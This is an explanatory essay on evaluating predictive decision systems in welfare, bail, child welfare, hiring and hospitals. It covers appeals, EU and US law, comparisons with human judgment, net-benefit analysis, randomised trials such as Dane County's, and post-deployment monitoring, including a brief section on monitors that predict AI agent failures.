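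How much staff time a model saves overall depends on how many people appeal. Suppose a welfare office receives 10,000 applications a year and its caseworkers spend half an hour on each. A model that replaces them saves 5,000 hours. It refuses 2,000 people, 400 of them wrongly, and each appeal takes three hours. The table assumes that people who were wrongly refused appeal at the same rate as those who were rightly refused, and that every appeal reaches the right decision.

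| Refused applicants who appeal | Hours spent on appeals | Hours saved overall | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 4,400 | 40 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 100% | 6,000 | −1,000 | 400 |

The office saves the most money when few people appeal, which leaves 360 wrong refusals in place. It therefore has a financial reason to make appeals difficult, and its accuracy figures give it no incentive to make them easier.

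However, caseworkers' decisions also needed an appeals process. If caseworkers refused as many people and faced as many appeals as the model, automation would save the full 5,000 hours however many people appealed. The dilemma arises only if the model causes more appeals or makes each one harder to decide. In Houston, appeals were harder because correcting one teacher's score meant paying to recalculate every score in the district.

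Some automated systems have working appeals. When a bank's fraud model blocks a card payment, the bank can text the customer to ask whether the payment was genuine. The customer knows the answer and can correct a mistake in seconds. American law also gives consumers the right to dispute errors in their credit reports, which lenders use to calculate scores. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 consumers checked their reports with expert help. About one in five got an error corrected, and about one in twenty moved into a better credit risk band as a result. The study provided that help, but most consumers have to find errors on their own.

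In both cases the dispute is about a fact that somebody can check. A defendant rated likely to reoffend can correct a wrong arrest count, but cannot prove they will not commit a crime next year. Wang and colleagues' dilemma is therefore weakest for models that look for existing errors, such as overpaid benefits, and strongest for those that forecast a person's behaviour. An appeal against a forecast requires somebody to judge the case again, which is the work the model was meant to replace. The appeal also helps only if that person is willing to overrule the score.

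### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For years credit agencies could argue that these rules did not apply to them, because the lender made the decision.

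In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a German lender that had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from the credit agency SCHUFA. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had nobody to ask about the score, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

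In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used their data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that describing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Eric Loomis had no right to such an explanation when he challenged his COMPAS score in Wisconsin.

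These rights depend on somebody complaining. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, instead places duties on companies and public bodies before anyone complains. Systems used to decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit generally count as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible, and public bodies will have to assess the effects on people's rights before using the systems. The duties were to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as these.

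Colorado has retreated further. In 2024 it passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI, which required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care but lets people correct wrong data and ask for human review of an unfavourable decision.

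American courts are deciding whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

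On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the further claims. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) explains that California's law against discrimination can cover applicants who live and seek jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it through the right procedure. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. No court has yet found that the tools discriminate.

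SCHUFA and Workday both argued that their customers made the decisions. The European court rejected this argument for scores that customers rely on heavily, while the American court has so far only let the plaintiffs try to prove their case.

### Who has to prove what

Wang and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of proof. A developer would have to show that a system avoids the seven flaws before anyone uses it, and missing or unclear evidence would count against the developer.

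One reason to put the burden of proof on agencies is that outsiders struggle to get the evidence. Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of public bodies for their models, code and data, and after nearly two years only Rotterdam had provided all three (the data by accident). A welfare recipient could not do this alone. Another reason is that institutions control whether the evidence exists. If claimants must prove that a model discriminates, an agency that never tests its model is harder to challenge than one that does. According to notes published by CNAF, its ethics working group concluded in November 2025 that it was up to the agency to show that its models were not discriminatory.

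No developer can prove that a model is free of every flaw. When Amsterdam shelved Smart Check, nobody demanded the same proof from the caseworkers who took over again. A strict burden of proof on new systems therefore protects old ones, including bad ones. Large vendors can also afford more paperwork than small ones, and paperwork does not make a model fair. Developers also can't vouch for everything their customers do. An employer might use a tool's ranking as one consideration among many, or look only at the first ten names.

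The burden of proof can be shared. In European discrimination cases, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other party must prove that there was none. Huang and Grote's standard for starting a review could work similarly for individual decisions. A refused loan applicant would point to a likely error, and the lender would then have to show that the refusal was correct.

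Evidence about groups needs a different rule, because individuals can't collect it. A job applicant sees only their own rejections, and an employer sees only its own applicants. A vendor whose tools screen applicants for many employers can compare far more easily how often people of different ages or races get through. Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. If it does, requiring it to hand over those tests would add little work, and applicants would not have to sue to see them.

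## Comparison with human judgment and written rules

A model that wrongly refuses 400 welfare applicants may still be worth using if the caseworkers it replaces would have wrongly refused 600. Many flaws of predictive models also affect human decisions. Judges never learn what the defendants they jailed would have done if released, and loan officers generalise from earlier customers. The best argument from defenders of prediction is therefore that a model need not be accurate or fair by an absolute standard, as long as it does better than whatever the institution would use instead.

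### Formulas and experts

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with formulas for seventy years. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime. The formulas nearly always did at least as well. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent.

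One reason is that people are inconsistent. Suppose a doctor weighs every symptom correctly but, at random, estimates risks 10 percentage points too high on some days and 10 points too low on others. A formula with the same weights avoids these swings, so its average squared loss is lower by 0.01 (0.1²).

Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. A formula may correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor broke a leg on Thursday should overrule it. However, experts tend to see such exceptions too often. Studies comparing experts with formulas also judge predictions against recorded outcomes, so a formula can score better than experts even when the recorded outcome is the wrong thing to predict.

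### A model and New York's judges

Bail decisions are well suited to testing a model against experts, because judges have to predict what a defendant will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the team trained its model to predict that risk.

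The team had to deal with selective labels, meaning that nobody knows whether jailed defendants would have come to court. It relied on cases reaching New York's judges almost at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100, 15 of whom miss court. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and let the model jail the ten it rates riskiest. If six of those ten missed court, the model would have released 80 people, 12 of whom missed court, three fewer than for the strict judge. The researchers can count these 12 because the lenient judge released all 90 defendants, so their outcomes are known.

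The team's main simulation also let the model release people whom judges had jailed. The team assumed that these people would have outcomes like those of released defendants with similar records. The model could cut missed court dates, which the team called "crime", by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Judges might have had other aims, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally, but Kleinberg and colleagues found that all categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

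This is strong evidence that the judges ranked defendants badly by risk. But the simulation replaced the judges, so it does not establish what would happen in real courts, where judges still make the decisions.

Some economists also argue that such models are exceptionally good value for public money. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, examined algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. Their measure was the *marginal value of public funds*:

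MVPF = benefit to the public / net cost to the government.

Suppose a bail model costs the government $1 million, saves it $5 million in jail costs, and brings the public benefits worth $2 million. The government's net cost is −$4 million. Economists call the marginal value of public funds (MVPF) infinite when the public gains and the government also saves money. All four algorithms had an infinite MVPF. A model that saved the government one dollar would also qualify, so the gains were not necessarily enormous. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that governments should fund more research and careful evaluation, but not necessarily expand these uses. A World Bank blog post on the paper explains that they consider even the most promising algorithms too uncertain to use without further testing.

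### The written rule that a model would replace

The alternative to a model is often a list of categories rather than an expert's judgment. When a programme cannot help everyone who qualifies, officials commonly rank applicants by characteristics such as age or income. Johnson and Zhang (2022) argue in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual* that researchers should compare algorithms with the "bureaucratic counterfactual", the method a bureaucracy would otherwise use. They studied the waiting lists that thousands of local governments use for housing vouchers, and the formulas that divide money between schools.

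These categories can be crude. If a city gives priority to people over 62, a homeless 30-year-old mother will rank below a pensioner who could live with relatives. Liu and colleagues describe the priorities for vouchers as a loose mix of values, including ties to the local community, health needs and traditional ideas about which poor people deserve help. Nobody has formally specified what the vouchers should achieve.

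Johnson and Zhang identify three differences between categories and algorithms: whether the basis for priority is formalised, the role of power, and whether people choose the rules or a model derives them from data. A council can favour local residents without explaining what this should achieve, whereas a developer has to specify a target. Johnson and Zhang conclude that researchers have neglected both the drawbacks of categories and the potential of algorithms to reduce inequalities.

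Applicants can read a category's rule, prove that they meet it, and often work out when they will qualify, advantages that a comparison of accuracy would miss. Families could plan around the minimum driving age, for example, before the fictional state of West Dakota abolished it. Categories are still a fairer benchmark than perfection, and a more realistic one than random selection, which Rotterdam used as the comparison for its welfare fraud model. *A Baseline that Matters* judges social policy algorithms against categories, and compares categories with a set of nearly optimal models rather than a single one.

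### Kentucky's judges

Most institutions give a prediction to a person who decides. In 1976, Kentucky began using a points checklist to rate defendants before trial. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version in force from March 2011, which had 12 questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and having no verified means of support added 1. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high, and judges learned the category but not the score.

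In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. These defendants made up 90 per cent of cases, but only 32 per cent of them had avoided money bail in the preceding months.

The law changed the advice but not the predictions, so the effect of the advice could be measured separately. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared cases on either side of the high-risk threshold before and after the law. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 per cent among cases just below the threshold. Some judges had probably ignored the risk categories until the law made them look at these. After allowing for this, Albright (2025) attributes a rise of 30 to 40 per cent to the recommendation alone.

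Albright argues that the law's recommendation let judges share the blame for a release with the legislature. If a released defendant commits a crime, people may blame the judge, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had avoided money bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants, mainly because judges who served populations with more Black defendants responded less to it.

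Such a gap can open even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties each have 100 moderate-risk defendants, and judges in both spare 30 per cent of them money bail. The first county has 90 white defendants and 10 Black defendants, and its judges follow the new advice more often, raising the share spared to 50 per cent. The second has 50 of each, and its judges change nothing. Across the two counties, 43 per cent of white defendants and 33 per cent of Black defendants are now spared money bail.

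Albright calculates that if the checklist's recommendation alone had decided bail, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average. With judges making the decisions, the actual difference was 9.3 points.

The law also achieved much less than legislators could have expected. The American Constitution Society (2018) calculates that following every recommendation would have raised the share of lower-risk defendants released before trial by 37 percentage points. The share rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail increased by 13 points in the first months, but that more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016.

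### Caseworkers who explained the score away

Researchers can rarely listen to people decide how to use a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where child welfare teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. They were supposed to discuss each report before looking at the score and making a final decision.

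Teams readily accepted scores that matched their own judgment. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but dismissed those in the middle, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". Another team found an 8 equally unhelpful. Yet children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of entering foster care, so an 8 was informative. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the score.

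When a score contradicted their decision, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool. They said that it gave too much weight to a family's history and to particular risks such as alcohol, and that it lacked context. The last objection was partly right, because the tool used 460 facts from past records and nothing from the current report, so a child's new injury could not affect the score. But some caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records.

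Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, both in favour of investigating, and no significant association between scores and decisions. They also found no evidence of staff resisting the tool on principle. The recordings were made in one county soon after the tool was introduced, when staff had received three hours of training, so later practice may differ.

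### Whether people improve on the model

Risk scores have had more effect elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more foster care and services to the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. But fewer reports are an imperfect sign of safety, partly because children in foster care no longer live with the family that someone might report.

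*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 4,681 families. Teams could consult a score when choosing which families to investigate, and did so in at least 73 per cent of decisions. Children's wellbeing improved, although the score drew only on records workers could already see. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) reports a smaller change across 121 counties, where officials confirmed maltreatment about 1 per cent less often among investigated children after adopting such tools. The decrease was concentrated among lower-risk, Hispanic and Black children. A confirmation is an official's decision, so the decrease doesn't prove that fewer children came to harm.

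These studies compare people who have a score with people who don't. The evidence on whether people with a score do better than the score alone is less encouraging. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw an AI system's predictions, although the system alone outperformed most of them.

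Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

People sometimes catch a model's mistakes. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examines a child-abuse hotline where a software fault displayed wrong scores. It finds no evidence that experienced staff were better at compensating for them, so an agency can't rely on experience as a safeguard. At most scores, staff also selected Black and white children for investigation at different rates. The paper attributes this gap to unequal exposure to the fault and to other features of the cases. Different investigation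 rates at the same score therefore don't prove that staff are prejudiced.

### Two inferences about bias and oversight

Bias in human decisions is a reason for institutions to use a model only if the model is less biased about the construct it is meant to measure, not just about a target such as arrests, which may reflect the same human biases. The decisions must also follow the model. New York's simulation assumed that they would. In Kentucky, judges followed the recommendation unevenly and widened a racial gap.

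Having a human make the final decision, which some argue makes a model safe, helps only if that person has information the model lacks, enough time to use it, and the ability to recognise when the model is wrong. In a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases that people override. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and a caseworker overrides 20 at random. About four overrides will correct a mistake and 16 will create one, so accuracy will fall to about 68 per cent. The caseworker would break even if ten of the 20 overrides corrected mistakes.

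A fair test of overrides also has to hold the number of releases or investigations constant. A judge who jails more people than the model recommends will see fewer missed court dates, even if the judge is bad at choosing whom to jail.

A model and its users may also be biased in different directions, as Amsterdam found with its Smart Check model and the city's caseworkers. The table gives an invented example with two groups, A and B, in which the caseworkers' mistakes are independent of the model's.

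| Who decides on an investigation | Needless investigations per 1,000 sound applications, group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 200 |
| Caseworkers alone | 200 | 100 |
| Both must agree | 20 | 20 |
| Caseworkers recheck the model's flags for A but accept those for B | 20 | 200 |

The same model and caseworkers can treat the groups equally or investigate one ten times as often as the other. Testing the model and the caseworkers separately would not tell the agency which of these is happening, so it has to test them working together.

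## Evaluating a system by its effects

An institution can put a predictive system through six tests, beginning with checks on stored records that cost little and affect nobody.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the target | Whether the recorded outcome is a fair stand-in for the construct | Whether the model predicts it well |
| Errors by group | Who would have borne the errors in past data | Whether the pattern will last in use |
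| Value of the decision | Whether the right flags are worth the wrong ones | Whether acting on a flag helps anyone |
| Trial in use | Whether the score changes decisions and outcomes | Whether the result holds elsewhere or later |
| Monitoring | Whether something has changed since the trial | Why it changed |
| Judgment by those affected | Whether they accept the system's aims and trade-offs | Whether the system works |

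### Checks before anyone uses the model

Liu and colleagues suggest testing a target's validity by repeating an evaluation with a different proxy, or under different assumptions about how the target relates to the construct. The conclusion is more credible if it stays the same.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) turns the first two tests into 11 questions for a hospital to ask, such as whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs and whether some groups' records have more gaps. The team tried the checklist on four models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. All four predict hospital use, which depends on insurance and access as well as illness. No validation study of any of the four had compared Black and White patients, so a hospital could not have learned from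 those studies which group the errors would affect more.

Some of the checklist's questions concern the people who will read the scores. The checklist cites an experiment in which judges read descriptions of defendants. Adding a risk estimate lowered the chance of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent and raised it for poor defendants from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent. Testing a model on past data cannot reveal this kind of harm.

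Developers can publish a *model card*, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, how they tested it and how well it performed for different groups. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A hospital could read a sepsis model's card and learn that nobody had tested the model on patients like its own. But the developer writes the card, and it usually describes the model rather than the effects of using it.

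Wang, Kapoor and colleagues offer a more adversarial document, a rubric of 27 questions based on the seven flaws they identify in predictive optimization. According to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, campaigners can use it to challenge a deployment and developers can use it to look for common pitfalls. The questions can expose claims that no system could meet, but a developer could answer all 27 without measuring how the system affects people.

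### Whether the flags are worth their cost

*Net benefit* puts right and wrong flags on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × w.

TP is the number of people the model flags correctly, FP is the number it flags wrongly, and n is the number tested. The weight w is the harm of a wrong flag relative to the benefit of a correct one. As with the loan model, the harms determine the threshold for acting, and a threshold of t corresponds to w = t/(1 − t). *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent, so for him w is 1/4.

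Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have the outcome, and a model correctly flags 70 of them but also wrongly flags 80 other people. The table compares using the model with two policies that need no model.

| Policy | w = 1/50 | w = 1/9 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model | +0.068 | +0.061 | −0.010 |
| Flag everyone | +0.082 | 0 | −0.800 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.061 is equivalent to 61 correct flags per 1,000 people with no wrong ones. If a flag leads to a phone call from a nurse, a wrong flag does little harm, so w might be 1/9, and the model is useful. If a flag sends an investigator to someone's home, w might be 1, and the agency would do better to flag nobody. If a wrong flag is almost harmless, with w at 1/50, the best policy is to flag everyone. The model is better than both flagging everyone and flagging nobody only when w is between about 0.04 and 0.88, although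 its accuracy is 89 per cent whatever the value of w.

*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) applies the same standard to a tool that screens for opioid misuse. A classifier adds value only if it does better than both treating everyone and treating nobody. Developers can plot net benefit against the threshold in a *decision curve*, so that readers with different values of w can see whether the classifier meets this standard for them.

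Calculating a model's net benefit from past data assumes that correctly flagging someone helps them. If a college flags a student who will leave whatever it does, the calculation still counts that flag as a full success. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) examined the evaluations that clinical researchers use. They concluded that, without data on the intervention's effects, these evaluations need strong assumptions, give only a best case, or measure nothing meaningful.

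### Randomising access to the score

Liu and colleagues want institutions to evaluate a predictive system as they would a new policy. Their framework separates the score, the decision and the outcome. A score helps only if it changes decisions and those decisions change outcomes. Staff may ignore even a perfect prediction, and a weak one might still help by making their decisions more consistent. The strongest test is to calculate the score for every case, show it to the decision-maker in a random selection of cases, and compare decisions and outcomes in those cases with the rest. Courts can run such a trial too, because a person still makes every decision.

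Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the effects of the Public Safety Assessment, whose violence flag fitted Cook County badly. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff calculated the scores for people appearing in court after an arrest. If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout with the scores and a recommendation. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signed promise to return, which costs the defendant nothing. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

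| | Judge saw the score (948 cases) | Judge did not (943 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed promise, no bail | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Missed a court date | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| New crime | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| New violent crime | 6.3% | 5.2% |

Chance could easily explain every difference in the table. But an average effect near zero could also result from good and bad changes that cancel out. Imai and colleagues therefore distinguished defendants who would offend only if released, those who would offend either way, and those who would not offend. A useful score should make judges stricter with defendants who would offend only if released, and more lenient with those who would not offend. Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, so the team had to assume that the records contained everything relevant that the judge knew. They then checked how much the results depended on this assumption.

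Tentative evidence suggested that the score made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. This widened an existing gap between the sexes, while racial differences hardly changed. The tool's recommendations also seemed needlessly severe unless a new crime was counted as a very serious harm.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's errors in the same trial without assuming that the records were complete. Two random groups of 1,000 defendants should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. If judges release 620 such people without bail when they see the score and 600 when they don't, seeing it has prevented 20 needless bail orders, even though nobody knows how many such people each group contains.

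By this method, the recommendations did not reduce the judge's errors. The judge disagreed with 30 per cent of the recommendations without seeing them and 24 per cent after seeing them. Following the tool automatically would have led to more errors about missed court dates and violent crime, mostly because it recommended bail for more people who would have behaved well. A language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge. These error rates give equal weight to a needless bail order and a missed offence, so a county much more concerned about violence might rank the judge and the tool differently. The result still differs sharply from the New York simulation, in which a model trained on local cases far outperformed judges.

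*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024), which reports the final results for all 30 months, found that showing judges the scores moved their decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 per cent avoided bail when the judge saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when the judge didn't. Crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change.

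Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, the tool ranked people poorly in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. Second, they estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of the people arrested. If that is right, even perfect predictions could have altered the outcome for at most one person in 20. A test of accuracy might have revealed the poor ranking, but it could not have shown that bail seldom changes behaviour.

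Courts in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the same tool in 2014 along with other policy changes. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court appointments or new charges. This result is better than Dane County's, but it reflects all the changes together, and the county had previously used another risk tool. The study therefore does not show whether adopting the tool alone would help other counties.

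Randomised trials also have limits. Liu and colleagues warn that judges may pay unusual attention to a score that appears in only half of their cases. Pre-trial scores can also affect plea bargaining, which a trial of bail decisions would not measure. Good results on a small scale may not hold on a larger one. A digital health service that did well in a pilot failed in a larger trial because its few staff took longer to reach each patient.

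### When falling accuracy is good news

Once a system is in use, its owner needs to know whether it still works, since clinical practice, record-keeping and software all keep changing (*Validation is not enough*, 2026). Measuring accuracy again can mislead, because a model looks less accurate when treatment prevents the outcomes it predicted, as with the drug for heart attacks.

Suppose a hospital model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 800 would deteriorate, so the model identifies 75 per cent of cases and 30 per cent of its flags are correct. Doctors then treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of the 60 from deteriorating. The records now show 20 flagged and 20 unflagged patients deteriorating, so the model appears to identify only half of all cases, with 10 per cent of its flags correct, even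 though it still predicts equally well who would deteriorate without extra treatment.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated this by simulating treatment in the data behind a published hospital model. The more often doctors acted on its warnings, and the better the treatment worked, the further its AUC fell. (A harmful model's AUC can rise, as van Amsterdam and colleagues proved.)

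One figure in the example stays reliable. Twenty of the 800 unflagged patients deteriorate both before and after the model is introduced, because it did not change their care. Ansari and colleagues show that this holds whenever a model influences treatment only through its alerts. To recover the other figures, they estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back, which in this example means the 40 patients whom doctors saved. In simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. The correction requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect that accounts for every important influence.

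Hospitals have simpler options, but each has a drawback. They could check the model only on untreated patients, but *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that most of these patients have a low predicted risk, so the check can raise false alarms. They could withhold scores for a few random patients, but this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the scores. Or they could track death rates, but these also vary with the seasons and with other changes in care.

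Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, recommend tracking both the model's performance and patients' outcomes. Either can worsen without the other. A model may keep its accuracy after tired nurses have stopped acting on its alerts, or lose some accuracy without harm because doctors have learned which alerts to ignore. Neither kind of monitoring establishes what caused a change, so Fosset and colleagues propose rules for when a warning sign should trigger a new trial.

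### Asking the people who will be scored

Evaluating a welfare system by its effects requires deciding how much a wrong refusal matters compared with a quick decision. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI systems that decide welfare claims faster than officials but wrongly reject more people. In the first two of their three studies, participants rated their preference for each trade-off from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

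| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrong rejections people accepted for a decision one week faster | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much lower benefit claimants rated AI than non-claimants did | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' ratings | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' ratings | 4.8 points | 0.9 points (not significant) |

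Non-claimants in the British study mispredicted claimants' answers even though participants earned a bonus for accuracy. Knowing a claimant, or having once claimed another benefit, did not detectably help. In the American study, both groups misjudged each other. Non-claimants therefore misjudged claimants in both studies, but the evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better is less consistent.

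The third study, also American, asked people to choose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants cared almost as much as non-claimants about wrong rejections, but only about half as much about speed. When an agency advertises faster decisions, claimants may therefore value this less than officials think.

In Britain, telling participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant did not significantly change the participants' preferences. Appeals can correct mistakes even if they don't reassure people, but an agency can't assume that offering them will win claimants over.

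The differences between the groups are modest, and the choices were hypothetical. A survey also cannot establish that a system is fair, because a majority may accept errors that affect other people. But this survey does give an agency good reason to involve claimants when it chooses a value for w. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports that the researchers want claimants to take part in developing such systems.

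### Language models and the errors that averages conceal

Language models now predict people's behaviour too, often from conversation. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models predicted the choices of 42 people in a game where both players gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The players could talk to their AI opponent before each choice. The table shows the models' accuracy in rounds where a player had announced a decision.

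| | Without the conversation | With the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All announced decisions | 73% | 74% |
| Players who kept their word | 76% | 95% |
| Players who broke it | 65% | 17% |

When the models were given the conversation, they predicted that players would do what they said. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because predictions improved for honest players but worsened for dishonest ones. A company that used such a model to decide which customers deserved a concession would give far too many to people who break their promises, and it could not detect the problem from the accuracy figure. The players were all from one Chinese university and the models answered without reasoning first, so other models may make this mistake less often.

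Aggregate figures can also measure the wrong thing. Developers build monitors that predict when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, is about to fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines whether these monitors detect failing attempts or just hard tasks. For example, an agent might fail 10 of 100 attempts at an easy task and 90 of 100 attempts at a hard one. A monitor that gives every attempt at the hard task the same high score, and every attempt at the easy task the same low one, would have an AUC of 0.90. But it could not tell which attempts at the same task were failing, which an operator needs to know before stepping in. The paper also cites work by Vasudev and colleagues in which a monitor that predicted failures well on past data reduced the agent's success, because it interrupted attempts that would have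 succeeded.

Few studies in this field test a system in use. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers on AI agents for purposes such as health care, education and disaster relief. Only 28 reported a real deployment or even a small trial. The survey relied mainly on titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some deployments or trials.

### Slow trials and flattering measures

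Developers object that a trial can outlast the model it tests. Dane County's final results came more than six years after the trial began. Fosset and colleagues add that the definition of a disease can change in the meantime, as that of sepsis did in 2016, and that a result from one hospital may not hold in another. They favour adaptive trials, whose design can change as results come in. Trials of sepsis alarms can be much shorter than trials of bail tools, because the outcome is known within days rather than years.

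The cost of a trial is a stronger objection when the expected effect is small. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in missed court dates from 30 to 27 per cent, a county would need about 3,500 cases in each half of a trial, nearly four times as many as Imai and colleagues analysed. A small county can't run that trial alone, but several could share one. Randomising can be cheap, as Dane County's use of case numbers shows. Skipping a trial can also be expensive. Smart Check passed its tests on past data, and Amsterdam learned that it did not work only through a live pilot.

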